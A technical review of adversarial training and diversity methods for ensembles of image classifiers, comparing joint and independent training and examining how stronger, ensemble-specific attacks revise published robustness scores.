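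The theorem covers simple fully connected networks and compares an ensemble of two with a single network of the same kind, so the ensemble has twice the parameters. It applies to errors on given inputs, not on the worst perturbation of each. It supports averaging under favourable conditions but does not show how to use a fixed compute budget.

Grefenstette and colleagues found that their four-member ensemble was more robust than any of its members. They suggested that each member might be more confident on the images where it was robust, and so have more influence on the average for those images, but they did not test this.

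The 2020 method of Bui and colleagues tries to produce this pattern deliberately. Each member trains on attacks against itself and on attacks against the other members. If it classifies another member's attacked image correctly, it trains to keep doing so. If it gets the image wrong, it trains to spread its probability evenly over all classes, which leaves the decision to the member that the attack targeted. In the three-member example, raising the fooled member from 0.1 to 0.5 would lift the average to 0.57 and correct all three errors, although no member would have become robust where it had been weak. (In practice, the method moves gradually between the two kinds of training according to the probability that the member gives the true class.)

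### Joint training changes two things

The shared attack and the shared loss are separate choices, so there are four ways to train an ensemble:

| Attack against | Loss to minimise | Value in the two-member example | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each member | Each member's own | 1.61 | Independent training |
| Each member | The average's | 1.61 | None |
| The average | Each member's own | 0.86 | None |
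| The average | The average's | 0.60 | Joint training |

In the second row, each member runs on its own altered copy of the image, and the developer averages the outputs before computing the loss. This trains the ensemble against an attacker who can give each member a different image, which no real attacker can do. In the third row, all members run on the same altered image, but the developer computes a separate loss for each member from its own output.

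The choice of loss affects how strongly each member learns. By the chain rule, the joint loss multiplies the gradient of member i's own loss by pᵢ / p̄, its probability for the true class divided by the ensemble's average. Under perturbation 1 in the example, this factor is 0.36 for the fooled member and 1.64 for the correct one, so the joint loss weakens the fooled member's correction and strengthens the correct member's update. With separate losses, the fooled member receives its full correction.

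*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) points out that minimising the sum of the members' losses is equivalent to training them independently, because they share no weights. A shared attack links their training, since the perturbation depends on every member's current weights. As one member improves, the attack shifts towards images and pixels where the others are weak.

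Early work rarely separated training the whole ensemble from combining members that are already robust. *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* (2020) counts only two ensemble methods that had been tested against the strong attack of Mądry and colleagues. It describes both as training the ensemble like a single huge network, on attacks against the whole ensemble.

### A shared attack with separate losses

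*Learning from Peers* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests the combination in the third row. Its method, collaborative ensemble adversarial training (CEAT), uses three small ResNet-20 networks in the main experiments. CEAT computes each perturbation against the average of the three networks, then updates each network on its own loss with its own optimiser.

CEAT also adds two penalties, one for differences between a member's outputs on the clean and attacked versions of an image, and one for differences between its output on the clean image and the true label. Both get more weight when the other two members disagree about the image, because this member's output is then most likely to decide the ensemble's.

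| Training method on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FASTEN, the most robust earlier method in the comparison | 81.2% | 51.4% | 47.7% |
| Shared attack and separate losses only | 85.5% | 56.4% | not given |
| Full CEAT, tuned for robustness | 85.7% | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Full CEAT, tuned for clean accuracy | 89.1% | 52.1% | 46.7% |

The second row is the most informative because it leaves out the penalties. A shared attack with separate losses beat the best earlier method by 5 points under PGD. Weighting the penalties by the other members' disagreement added less than 1 point. The plain version might do less well under AutoAttack, which lowered the full method's accuracy from 59% to 52%. Li and colleagues found that a larger weight on the attacked-image penalty raised accuracy under PGD but slightly lowered it under stronger attacks, so PGD probably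 overstates that penalty's benefit.

This does not show that separate losses are better than a shared one, since Li and colleagues did not train the same networks on the loss of the average. They argue that three earlier methods suffered because the members shared an optimiser. Sharing one should make no difference by itself, because an optimiser that works on the sum of the members' losses makes the same updates as separate optimisers with the same settings. But the three earlier methods used the Adam optimiser for 150 epochs, while CEAT used gradient descent with momentum for 120. The earlier methods also had diversity penalties of their own.

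CEAT's absolute scores are surprisingly high. A single ResNet-20 in Dbouk and Shanbhag's study reached 73.2% clean and 42.0% robust accuracy. CEAT's three networks roughly match that study's averaged ensemble of four ResNet-18s (85.1% and 52.2%), although one ResNet-18 needs about 14 times the FLOPs of a ResNet-20. The attacks differ, and networks with the same name can differ in width, but comparisons within CEAT's own experiments are safer to use than its absolute scores.

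A second, smaller piece of evidence comes from Dbouk and Shanbhag's algorithm BARRE, which trains members in sequence for an ensemble that will run one of them at random. BARRE computes each perturbation against all members so far, then trains the newest member on its own loss on the perturbed input. Compared with independently trained members used in the same way, BARRE raised robust accuracy from 51.4% to 52.1% for ResNet-18 and from 45.8% to 47.4% for ResNet-20. These small gains may not come entirely from the shared attack, since BARRE also starts each new member from the previous one's weights.

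The members also became weaker individually. BARRE's fourth ResNet-18 was 43.1% accurate when attacked alone, compared with 48.7% for its independently trained counterpart. A shared attack can therefore make members depend on one another even when each has its own loss.

Deng and Mu's method, iGAT, uses shared attacks more selectively. It creates adversarial examples against the whole ensemble, distributes them among the members by a probabilistic rule, and adds a penalty for the worst member's failures. They added iGAT to four existing ensemble defences and report improvements of up to 17% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Because iGAT changes both the examples and the penalty, these results do not show how much each change contributed.

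### Training on a harder shared attack

A developer can also keep one perturbation for the whole ensemble but choose it with the aim of fooling every member, as TA-MOO does. An attack on the average can succeed by making one member very confident in a wrong answer. At each step, TA-MOO computes the gradient of each member's loss with respect to the pixels and searches for a weighted combination that raises all the losses together, giving less weight to members that the image already fools. With four members, this takes 1.96 seconds per image, about three times as long as the 0.64 seconds for an equally weighted attack.

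The 2023 study by Bui and colleagues also used TA-MOO for training and measured robust accuracy with 20-step PGD. For three MobileNets, training with TA-MOO instead of ordinary PGD raised robust accuracy from 32.8% to 38.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 80.4% to 79.2%. For a mixed ensemble of a ResNet-18, a MobileNet and an EfficientNet, it raised robust accuracy from 37.4% to 41.3% and lowered clean accuracy from 86.5% to 82.6%. The choice of perturbation can therefore change robust accuracy by 4 to 5 points, about as much as joint training did in 2018.

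But the mixed ensemble's results are weak evidence for using ensembles. The same study reports 42.1% robust accuracy for a single ResNet-18, slightly more than the best three-network ensemble that contained one. The single network had more training, with 200 epochs and 20 attack steps compared with the ensemble's 100 epochs and 10 steps. Still, these results provide no evidence that extra computation is better used on TA-MOO than on training the ResNet-18 for longer.

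### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares both kinds of loss on the same members under the same shared attack, and none combines separate attacks with the loss of the average. It is therefore still unclear what caused the 5-point gain in 2018. Training two Wide ResNets with each of the four combinations of attack and loss, using the same schedule and a strong final test, could settle this without giving any combination a larger compute budget.

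If the shared attack accounts for most of the gain, a developer can train each member on its own loss, which fully corrects the member when it is wrong. If the gain depends on the shared loss, the developer must accept weaker correction of individual members in exchange for a more robust average.

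## Is a jointly trained ensemble still an ensemble?

Joint training puts little pressure on each member to be accurate by itself, and in the 2018 experiment the members came to depend heavily on one another. Grefenstette and colleagues tested each network in their four-member joint ensemble alone:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 63.8% | 34.4% |
| Member 2 | 79.1% | 43.9% |
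| Member 3 | 69.1% | 38.7% |
| Member 4 | 49.0% | 23.7% |
| All four, averaging probabilities | 87.6% | 49.7% |
| All four, averaging logits | 86.4% | 48.7% |

The members averaged 65% accuracy on clean images. A single network of the same design, adversarially trained by itself, reached 84%, which was 5 points higher than the best member. The worst member misclassified half of the clean images.

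Grefenstette and colleagues tested the ensemble with a stronger attack than the ones in the paper's main tables. The attack uses the logits because a very confident softmax can push the gradients close to zero. They kept doubling the number of steps until accuracy stopped falling. The ensemble's accuracy dropped from about 52% to 49.7%. They did not run this attack on the wide single network, so some of the ensemble's lead might disappear if both faced it.

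### One network with parallel branches

If four networks run side by side and a final layer averages their outputs, the result is a single network with four branches that never exchange information. Joint adversarial training treats it as a single network, with one attack against the whole and one loss on the averaged output. Webb, Reynolds and colleagues (2019), in *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble*, ask whether such a system is an ensemble or "one big model".

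The answer matters to anyone who wants to use the members separately. If a developer drops one of several independently trained robust networks, the rest still work as classifiers. Keeping only member 2 of the 2018 ensemble saves three quarters of the computation but lowers clean accuracy by 8.5 points and accuracy under attack by 5.8. Running one of the four at random for each image would give 65% clean accuracy. Replacing a member is also awkward because the other three learned to compensate for the old one's errors, so the developer would probably have to train the replacement alongside them.

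Webb and colleagues measured this dependence on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing, using 256 networks with four hidden units each and no attacks. After independent training, they could drop many networks with little loss of accuracy, but adding more no longer helped. Joint training made the full ensemble more accurate, but its accuracy fell sharply when networks were dropped. Training on a blend of 99% joint loss and 1% of the members' own losses matched the accuracy of joint training, and the ensemble kept that accuracy even with more than half of its networks missing.

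Some theory supports treating a jointly trained ensemble as a single network. In *Collegial Ensembles*, Littwin, Myara and colleagues (2020) prove that when m identical networks of width n are trained as one model, their training behaves more like that of a very wide network as m × n grows. Parameters grow as m × n², so doubling the number of members doubles m × n, while using the same parameters to widen a single network raises it by only 41%. That would favour a jointly trained pair over one wider network, but the theorem covers fully connected networks with a squared-error loss and no attacker.

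Evidence from adversarially trained networks with internal branches is less encouraging. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) varied the block design of a residual network while holding its size close to 265 million parameters. In "bottleneck" blocks, which narrow the channels before the main convolution, splitting that convolution into four parallel paths left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 57.5% under 20-step PGD and raised it from 55.1% to 55.5% under another attack. Letting each path pass its output to the next then added 2.0 points under PGD and 1.4 under the other attack. In the plainer block that Wide ResNets use, parallel paths reduced robustness.

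These paths rejoin at the end of every block, whereas ensemble members are combined only at the output, so the result doesn't apply directly to ensembles. It does suggest that dividing a network into branches adds little robustness by itself, and that the benefit may come from communication between branches, which an ensemble lacks.

In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Huang, Bu and colleagues (2022) report a far higher score for a branched network, up to 67.3% under AutoAttack. Their network sends each image at random to one of four Wide ResNets, which they train one after another with a penalty for similar features. They write that random routing invalidates white-box attacks because it has no gradient, and that with a differentiable choice of branch the network would "still be very vulnerable". This describes gradient masking. An attacker could average the gradients of all four branches,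 so the score is not good evidence of robustness.

### Diversity and learner collusion

Jeffares and colleagues explain the weakness of jointly trained members with an identity:

ensemble loss = average member loss − diversity

Diversity here means whatever makes up the difference between the two losses. Its formula depends on the loss and on how the ensemble combines its members:

| Loss and combination | Diversity |
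|---|---|
| Squared error, averaged predictions | the average over i of (fᵢ − f̄)² |
| Cross-entropy, averaged probabilities | the average over i of ln( p̄ / pᵢ ), for the true class |
| Cross-entropy, averaged logits | the average over i of the KL divergence from the ensemble's prediction to member i's |

*The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The second row is the gap between the joint loss and the mean of the members' losses under one shared perturbation.*

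Suppose two members must predict 10 and both answer 11. The ensemble's squared error is 1, the average member error is 1, and diversity is zero. If one member's answer then shifts down by 5 and the other's shifts up by 5, they answer 6 and 16. Their average is still 11 and the ensemble's error is still 1, but the average member error is now 26 and diversity is 25. Jeffares and colleagues use the term "learner collusion" for this kind of increase in diversity, which does not improve the ensemble's prediction.

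To see when it appears, they trained ensembles on a blend of the two objectives:

(1 − β) × average member loss + β × ensemble loss

The training objective equals the average member loss minus β times the diversity. Setting β to 0 trains the members independently, and setting it to 1 trains them jointly. Above 1, the objective has no minimum, because pushing the members apart can lower it without limit.

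On four regression datasets, diversity on test data stayed low for most values of β, then rose sharply as β approached 1, often to well above the ensemble's error. Subtracting each member's constant offset relative to the ensemble average leaves the ensemble's predictions unchanged, yet it typically removed about half of the diversity at β = 1. Dropping 20%, 40% or 60% of the members also seriously hurt performance only near β = 1. These results show that the effect occurs, at least in regression.

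Whether it causes poor accuracy is harder to establish. Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art*, point out that extra diversity does not reduce the ensemble's training loss, because the average member loss rises by the same amount. Their arithmetic is right, as the example shows (26 − 25 is still 1), so joint training permits collusion but does not reward it. A constant offset that cancels on training data also cancels on test data, so it cannot harm the full ensemble. Jeffares and colleagues found a dataset of Facebook posts on which diversity rose sharply but test error hardly changed. Any harm must come from offsets that vary between examples and cancel only on the training examples.

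Joint training also worked for Özdogan and colleagues, who decode speech sounds from recordings of brain activity. They run one network on many recordings of the same sound, average the logits, and train on the loss of that average. With 100 recordings per sound, accuracy averaged over the classes was 64.1%, compared with 11.3% when they trained on single recordings and averaged the probabilities afterwards. But all the "members" are the same network with the same weights, receiving interchangeable inputs, so it cannot learn to shift one member's outputs permanently up and another's down. The result is therefore little evidence about collusion between separate networks.

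### Joint training on ordinary images

For separate networks and unaltered images, the record of joint training is poor. Jeffares and colleagues compared it with independent training for eight kinds of ensemble on ImageNet, averaging probabilities in both cases. Independent training won every time, by between 4 and 14 points:

| Members | Independent | Joint |
|---|---|---|
| Five ResNet-18s | 68.10% | 62.74% |
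| Three ResNet-34s | 73.11% | 68.91% |
| Three DenseNets | 70.62% | 60.81% |
| Five SqueezeNets | 56.25% | 42.69% |

The accuracies in this table are low. PyTorch's pretrained ResNet-18 reaches about 70% alone, more than five ResNet-18s reach together here. The networks were probably undertrained, which could exaggerate the gap, because Jeffares and colleagues found on CIFAR that joint training also fits the training set more slowly. But with five ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, β = 1 again gave the worst test accuracy, and the gap between training and test loss was larger than for independent training.

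Webb and colleagues found that the size of the members matters. On CIFAR-100, they trained ensembles of DenseNets that each filled about 12 GB of memory and averaged their logits:

| Ensemble | Error, independent | Error, half and half | Error, joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 larger DenseNets | 17.8% | 18.8% | 22.1% |
| 8 medium DenseNets | 19.9% | 20.0% | 25.7% |
| 16 smaller DenseNets | 25.0% | 23.5% | 29.6% |

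With 16 simple convolutional networks instead, the best blend moved steadily towards joint training as the members shrank from 1.2 million parameters to 70,000. For the tiny Fashion-MNIST networks, independent training gave 16.3% error, and a blend with 95% joint loss gave 10.3%. Webb and colleagues conclude that joint training suits members too small to solve the task alone. In large members they saw "model dominance", where a single network accounts for nearly all of the ensemble's performance and the other networks' weights barely change from their random starting values. The dominant network was already ahead by the third epoch.

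*Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures* (Lin, Frazier and colleagues, 2026) offers a newer explanation, based on optimisation. When an ensemble averages its members' probabilities, a wrong member gets only a weak correction. The correction is close to zero when the member's "responsibility", its share of the total probability on the true class, is close to zero. The paper calls this responsibility starvation and proves that the correcting gradient shrinks towards zero as the members become certain of their answers, however wrong some of them are. In an ensemble of eight, giving the members' own losses a weight of 0.1 guarantees each member at least a tenth of an equal share.

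They tested this on eight low-rank adapters, small add-on modules that share one language model. After purely joint training of a Llama model, one adapter had less than 1% of the responsibility on 75% of the test questions in a reasoning benchmark. The 0.1 weight lowered the joint loss on held-out questions for all four language models they tried. With one of these models, Qwen3-4B, purely joint training also ended with the highest joint loss of six blends on the training data. Since purely joint training optimises only that loss, this result shows that it has an optimisation problem, though it may have other problems too.

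Starvation cannot fully explain the poor results, however. When an ensemble averages logits, every member gets the same gradient on an example, no matter how wrong its own prediction is, and joint training still did badly in the tests by Jeffares and colleagues and by Webb and colleagues. Collusion and starvation may both occur, in proportions that depend on the averaging rule and the length of training.

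Ensemble members can be weak alone because they have specialised. *Joint End-to-End Training of Weighted BP Decoder Ensembles* (2026) describes an ensemble of ten decoders that recover messages from a noisy channel. Joint training cut the ensemble's failure rate from 0.81% to 0.28% of messages, although each decoder became worse alone. The average overlap between two decoders' failures (the messages both failed on, as a share of those at least one failed on) fell from 0.885 to 0.315. The method makes the decoders specialise by updating only the best one on each message. The 2018 members could be specialists of this sort or merely half-trained, and we can't tell which from their accuracies alone.

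### Why would attacks reverse the result?

Joint training usually lowers ordinary accuracy, but in a 2018 paper it raised robust accuracy by 5 points over separate training. The paper seems to show both effects. Without adversarial training, clean accuracy at the end of training fell from 94% for one or two networks to 91% for four, and the ensembles apparently trained on the loss of their averaged output. With adversarial training, clean accuracy rose from 82% for one network to 85% for two and 87% for four.

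No study has explained the reversal. What follows are three hypotheses.

The collusion hypothesis is that adversarial training removes harmful collusion because the attack exposes it. If two members' errors cancel on an image but not on slightly altered versions of it, an attack on the average will find a version where they don't cancel, and the next update will correct the error. Constant offsets would survive because they cancel on every image, but they don't harm the full ensemble. This would explain how the 2018 members could perform so poorly alone and still work well together.

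The difficulty hypothesis follows from the results of Webb and colleagues, in which small members benefit from joint training. Resisting attacks takes more capacity than classifying clean images, so a network that is large for the ordinary task may be small for the robust one. Robust overfitting counts against the hypothesis, because networks that can overfit attacked training images may not be short of capacity.

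The overfitting hypothesis is that overfitting made the separately trained networks poor baselines. The single networks lost some robust accuracy late in training, while the joint pair did not. The pair still leads when each model's best checkpoint is used, but a schedule with an earlier stop might have raised the other networks' peaks. Joint training's slowness could be an advantage if it delays robust overfitting.

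A single experiment could separate the three. One could train pairs of Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, using both the joint loss and the members' own losses with each of three kinds of image: unaltered, attacked through the pair's average, and attacked through a fixed outside network. The perturbation limit for the outside attack would be set so that its images are as hard for the pair as those from the direct attack. Test images would be altered in the same way as the training images. Doing this with narrow and wide members gives twelve configurations, or 36 runs with three random seeds each.

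| Hypothesis | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Collusion | The joint loss wins only when the attack targets the pair's own average |
| Difficulty | The joint loss wins on both kinds of attacked image, and by more with narrow members |
| Overfitting | The joint loss leads at the end of training but not when each pair stops at its peak on held-out images |

*On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) reports clear benefits from choosing when to stop training by the ensemble's validation score instead of each member's own. A pair trained on separate losses should also be stopped this way, or the joint pair will have an advantage unrelated to its loss.

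Another useful test would be a pair trained with a 1% weight on the members' own losses. Including these losses takes almost no extra computation, since training already produces each member's output. If that pair kept the 5-point gain and its members worked well alone, a defender could have the robustness of joint training and still drop or replace a network later.

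## Do measured ensemble gains survive stronger attacks?

The 5-point gain from joint training matters only if the ensemble is really more robust, and weak attacks can make ensembles look more robust than they are. In the 2018 experiment, a longer attack cut the undefended pair's accuracy from 38% to 2%. Stronger attacks have since cut the scores of several ensemble defences, some to almost zero, but ensembles with adversarial training have lost far less.

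### How averaging hides weaknesses

White-box attacks follow the gradient of the loss, and averaging probabilities can make that gradient a poor guide. Suppose there are two classes, and let zᵢ be member i's margin, the logit of the true class minus the logit of the other. If the member gives the true class a probability of pᵢ, the gradient of the average with respect to the pixels is:

∇ₓ p̄ = the average over i of [ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ) ∇ₓ zᵢ ]

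The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is close to zero whenever a member is nearly certain, whether right or wrong. It is about 0.2 for a margin of 1 and about 0.000006 for a margin of 12. In an ensemble of two such members, the one with a margin of 1 has about 32,000 times as much influence on the direction of the attack, even if a small change to the image would flip the other member's prediction.

The attack can also stall after fooling one of two members. If one is confidently wrong and the other confidently right, their average probability is near one half and a slight change would fool the pair, but both members' gradients are close to zero. PGD tolerates small gradients because it uses only their sign, but in 32-bit arithmetic a probability rounds to exactly 1 once the margin passes about 17, and that member's gradient becomes zero. A single network can have this problem at the start of an attack,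 but once it is confidently wrong, the attack has succeeded.

Members' gradients can also cancel out. If brightening a pixel raises one member's loss and lowers another's equally, the average gradient for that pixel is zero, although each member is sensitive to it. Yu, Gao and Xu (2022), in *MORA*, give this and softmax averaging as the two reasons that standard attacks overestimate the robustness of ensembles. They point out that an attack on the ensemble's loss can fool most members and still leave the ensemble correct. Their own attack could fool ensembles that average logits while most of the eight members were still correct.

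Running an attack for longer helps with some of these problems, but measured accuracy can still be too high after it stops falling. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) increased the attack on an eight-member ensemble from 50 steps to 1,000, at a perturbation limit of 0.01, and concluded that it had converged because accuracy fell only from 58.0% to 57.8%. Yu and colleagues later used a different attack at the same limit and found much lower accuracies for the same kind of ensemble.

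### The 2018 paper's own checks

Grefenstette and colleagues tried several versions of the stronger attack that lowered their four-member joint ensemble's accuracy to 49.7%. All targeted the members' logit margins to avoid masking by the softmax. One version attacked a randomly chosen member at each step, another used the mean of the four members' losses, and another used the largest of the four losses. Using the mean worked best, and accuracy stopped falling after about 100 steps.

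They also attacked the same four members with their logits averaged, and this version kept 48.7% accuracy. It has no softmax that could interfere with the attack, so the attack can differentiate exactly the function that makes the prediction. Grefenstette and colleagues argue that if PGD is close to optimal here, the original ensemble's true accuracy under attack is unlikely to be much lower than 48.7%.

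The argument is reasonable but indirect, because the two versions combine the members differently and an image that fools one may not fool the other. The agreement to within a point is still good evidence against severe masking, which hid about 50 points in the worst cases below. Grefenstette and colleagues acknowledge they cannot completely rule out a stronger attack.

The wide single network kept 47% accuracy under the ordinary 500-step attack, so if the four-member ensemble's true accuracy is close to 49.7%, the ensemble would stay at least 2.7 points ahead. But it has nearly twice as many parameters as the single network. Grefenstette and colleagues report no such check for the two-member ensemble, which is the fairer comparison.

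The experiments that measured the 5-point lead predate AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in March 2020. It is hard to guess from other ensembles how AutoAttack would change that lead. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, switching from 20-step PGD to AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of one adversarially trained ensemble by 3.7 points and another by 7.5. If the drops for the joint pair and the wide network also differed by 3.8 points, the change could remove most of the lead or nearly double it.

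### Four defences built on diversity

Adversarial training is slow and lowers clean accuracy, so some researchers tried to get robustness from differences between ensemble members. Each member could be easy to fool, as long as no small change to the input fooled enough of them at once. ADP, GAL, TRS and DVERGE each penalise a different kind of similarity.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* introduced ADP, which penalises members for agreeing about the wrong classes. ADP removes the true class from each member's probabilities, scales the rest to a vector of length one, and rewards the ensemble for the volume these vectors span. With two members, the squared volume is 1 − c², where c is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Members can still agree on the right answer, so clean accuracy drops little. But two networks can rank the wrong classes differently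 on a clean photograph and still be vulnerable to the same change in its pixels.

GAL, a 2019 method by Kariyappa and Qureshi, penalises similar gradients. If members' gradients with respect to the pixels point in different directions, a step that harms one member should do less harm to the others. Suppose k members have gradients of length one, with an average pairwise cosine of c. The average gradient then has length:

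√( (1 + (k − 1)c) / k )

This equals 1 when all gradients point the same way and 0.35 when eight gradients are at right angles. It falls to zero when c reaches −1/(k − 1), its lowest possible value. Fully minimising this penalty therefore erases the gradient an attacker would follow. Some of the benefit is real, since a small average gradient means tiny changes have little effect on the average output. But gradients can change direction within the usual limit of 8/255, and then the gradient at the original image gives little information about the worst change nearby.

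*TRS* (2021) tries to fix this by also penalising steep losses around each image, so that the gradient at the image describes the loss over a larger neighbourhood. Its training loss is the members' average loss on clean images plus a penalty averaged over every pair of members, with separate weights for gradient similarity and steepness.

DVERGE works on the images that fool each member. For each training step, the developer takes a photograph of, say, a ship and alters it slightly until a hidden layer of member j responds as it would to a particular photograph of a dog. The altered picture still looks like a ship, so it reveals what member j mistakes for a dog. Every other member then trains to label it "ship". Written out, member i minimises:

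the sum over j ≠ i of L( mᵢ(x′ⱼ), ship )

where x′ⱼ is the picture altered to mislead member j. A member never trains on pictures altered to mislead itself, so it can go on using fragile patterns as long as the others do not share them. This is also why DVERGE keeps high clean accuracy.

### What diversity achieved

Yang and colleagues compared ADP, GAL and DVERGE on CIFAR-10 using ensembles of ResNet-20 networks that average probabilities. They state perturbation limits on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.03 is roughly the usual 8/255 and 0.01 about a third of it. They also trained ensembles adversarially with a shared attack on the whole ensemble. With eight members, they found:

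| Training | Clean accuracy | White-box, 0.01 | White-box, 0.02 | White-box, 0.03 | Transfer, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 2.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ADP | 93.4% | 12.7% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0% |
| GAL | 92.4% | 38.8% | 9.4% | 0.9% | 21.7% |
| DVERGE | 91.1% | 56.5% | 26.3% | 10.7% | 65.0% |
| Adversarial, shared attack | 79.4% | 70.9% | 60.8% | 48.9% | 74.9% |
| DVERGE plus adversarial | 85.0% | 72.3% | 57.8% | 40.8% | 76.8% |

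*Averages of three training runs, on 1,000 test images. The white-box attack is 50-step PGD from five random starts. The transfer column counts an image only if the ensemble classifies all 30 altered versions of it correctly.*

The measured robustness of the diversity methods depends largely on the perturbation limit. At 0.01, DVERGE classifies more than half of the test images correctly under attack, and GAL more than a third. At the usual limit, DVERGE classifies about a tenth correctly and GAL almost none. The adversarially trained ensemble is more accurate under attack than all three diversity methods at every limit in the table.

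DVERGE also saves little training time. With three members, it took 10.5 hours on one graphics card, compared with 11.5 for adversarial training, 7.5 for GAL and 2 for ADP. Its white-box accuracy at 0.03 was 2.2%, compared with 48.2% for adversarial training, so a defender who expects white-box attacks would lose nearly all of the robustness to save 9% of the training time.

DVERGE reduced transfer between ensemble members, as its designers intended. With three members, only 3% to 6% of the adversarial examples that fooled one member also fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% for ADP. Yet an attack on the average still fooled the ensemble on nearly every image. Transfer tests use perturbations built against one member without considering the others. A white-box attacker can instead search for a perturbation that fools the combination, and one can exist even when transfer is low.

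DVERGE does better against an attacker who lacks the weights. It resisted transferred attacks on 65% of images, about 10 points less than adversarial training, but was about 12 points more accurate on clean images. Some defenders might accept that. However, these attacks were built on ordinary ensembles. When Yang and colleagues built them on separate ensembles also trained with DVERGE, accuracy fell to 32%, so much of the protection depends on the attacker not knowing which defence is in use.

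ADP's scores also show a common sign of gradient masking. At a perturbation size of 0.02, its eight-member ensemble kept 4.9% accuracy under white-box attack but only 0.4% under transferred attacks, which should be weaker. Yang and colleagues noticed this and suggested that ADP obscures its gradients.

Combining DVERGE with adversarial training raised clean accuracy by 5.6 points but lowered white-box accuracy by 8.1 points at a perturbation limit of 0.03. The two ensembles differ in more than the diversity term, because Yang and colleagues attacked each member separately in the combined method. Their results with more members are better evidence that the term reduces robustness. The term sums over all the other members, so its weight increases with ensemble size, and robust accuracy fell from 44.1% with three members to 40.8% with eight. Halving the term's weight with eight members raised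 robustness at large perturbation limits. Diversity therefore seems to use network capacity that robustness needs, although it helps slightly at 0.01 and against transferred attacks.

Adding members to the plain adversarially trained ensemble barely changed its white-box accuracy, which was 48.2% with three members, 48.5% with five and 48.9% with eight. The difference is too small to distinguish from chance with 1,000 test images, and eight members take 2.7 times the computation of three. As in the 2018 experiment, most of the benefit of joint attacks came from the first few members.

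### Re-evaluation with an attack made for ensembles

Yu and colleagues designed MORA to attack ensembles. During the attack, it adjusts each member's weight according to how easily that member can be used to change the ensemble's answer. They tested it on ensembles that average probabilities, average logits or take a majority vote, and reported that it succeeded more often than earlier attacks, including AutoAttack, often with far less computation.

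In Yu and colleagues' plots for eight members at a limit of 0.01, accuracy ranges from about 15% to 40% for GAL and from about 40% to 56% for DVERGE, depending on the attack and how long it ran. At 0.02, most of the defences they tested had accuracies at or near 0%. Yang and colleagues had measured 26.3% for DVERGE, 9.4% for GAL and 4.9% for ADP at that limit. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, most were close to 0% at 0.01. Yu and colleagues trained the TRS ensembles themselves, so a poor reproduction may account for part of the TRS result.

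The exception was DVERGE with adversarial training. When the ensemble averaged probabilities, *MORA* lowered its robust accuracy by only 1 to 2 points. The ensembles that lost far more used the same networks, the same averaging rule and much the same diversity term, so adversarial training probably explains the smaller loss.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's 2024 defence, "Ensemble everything everywhere", shows that passing AutoAttack is not enough to establish that an ensemble is robust. It builds an ensemble from a single network. It stacks noisy copies of the image at several resolutions, attaches a small classifier to each of several intermediate layers, and combines the classifiers with a rule called CrossMax. For each class, the rule subtracts the highest score given by any layer, then ranks the resulting scores and uses one from below the top, so that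 no single layer can decide the answer. The standard version has no adversarial training and needs only one pass through the network per prediction, so it would use very little compute for an ensemble.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained it with the published code and attacked it within the usual limit of 8/255:

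| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 89% | 64% |
| Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | 62% | 48% |
| Robust accuracy, attacks adapted to the defence | 11% | 14% |

They tested only 100 images from each dataset, so the standard error is about 5 points for the 62% figure and 3 for the 11% figure, far too small for sampling error to explain the fall. CrossMax and the random noise had both masked the gradients. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples made against a copy of the defence that used an ordinary mean instead of CrossMax reduced the real defence's accuracy from 54% to 33%, before the attack was adjusted for the noise.

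Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues also showed that a simple check would have revealed the problem. They altered the classifier so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the attack from the original evaluation. The attack found one in only 60% of cases, so it was too weak to support a claim of high robustness.

Re-evaluations need checking too. An error in the first version of this re-evaluation allowed perturbations up to ten times larger than the limit. Fort found the error, and the figures above come from the corrected version. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues saved the altered images from their amended attack to disk and tested them with a separate program.

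Fort and Lakshminarayanan also combined their method with adversarial training and reported higher robust accuracy, rivalling or exceeding the best published defences. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues did not test that version because neither the models nor the training code were public. Adversarial training would probably prevent a fall to 11%, but AutoAttack scores are poor evidence that the ensemble adds any robustness, because they badly overstated that of the version without adversarial training.

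### Testing an ensemble against a single network

The gains of adversarially trained ensembles have held up best under stronger attacks at the usual perturbation limit. This is evidence that their absolute scores are accurate to within a few points. It is harder to tell whether an ensemble beats one larger network, because an error of a few points in either score could reverse the result.

Testing with AutoAttack alone would probably favour the ensemble. AutoAttack is already close to the strongest available test for the best single networks. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) combined 17 attacks against top-ranked CIFAR-10 defences and found accuracies at most 0.99 points lower than under AutoAttack. Ensembles have lost much more when researchers adapted the attack to them. Tests can overrate single networks too. *Imbalanced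 Gradients* (2020) describes attacks that fail because one part of the loss dominates the gradient, and reports six defences that lost more than 2 points to an attack that corrects for this.

A fair test would run AutoAttack on both classifiers, then add attacks designed for ensembles, including some that work on logits and some that transfer from individual members. The test should also use every applicable attack on the single network. An image should count as robust only if the classifier still labels it correctly under every attack used. Each attack should run until accuracy stops falling, however much compute that takes.

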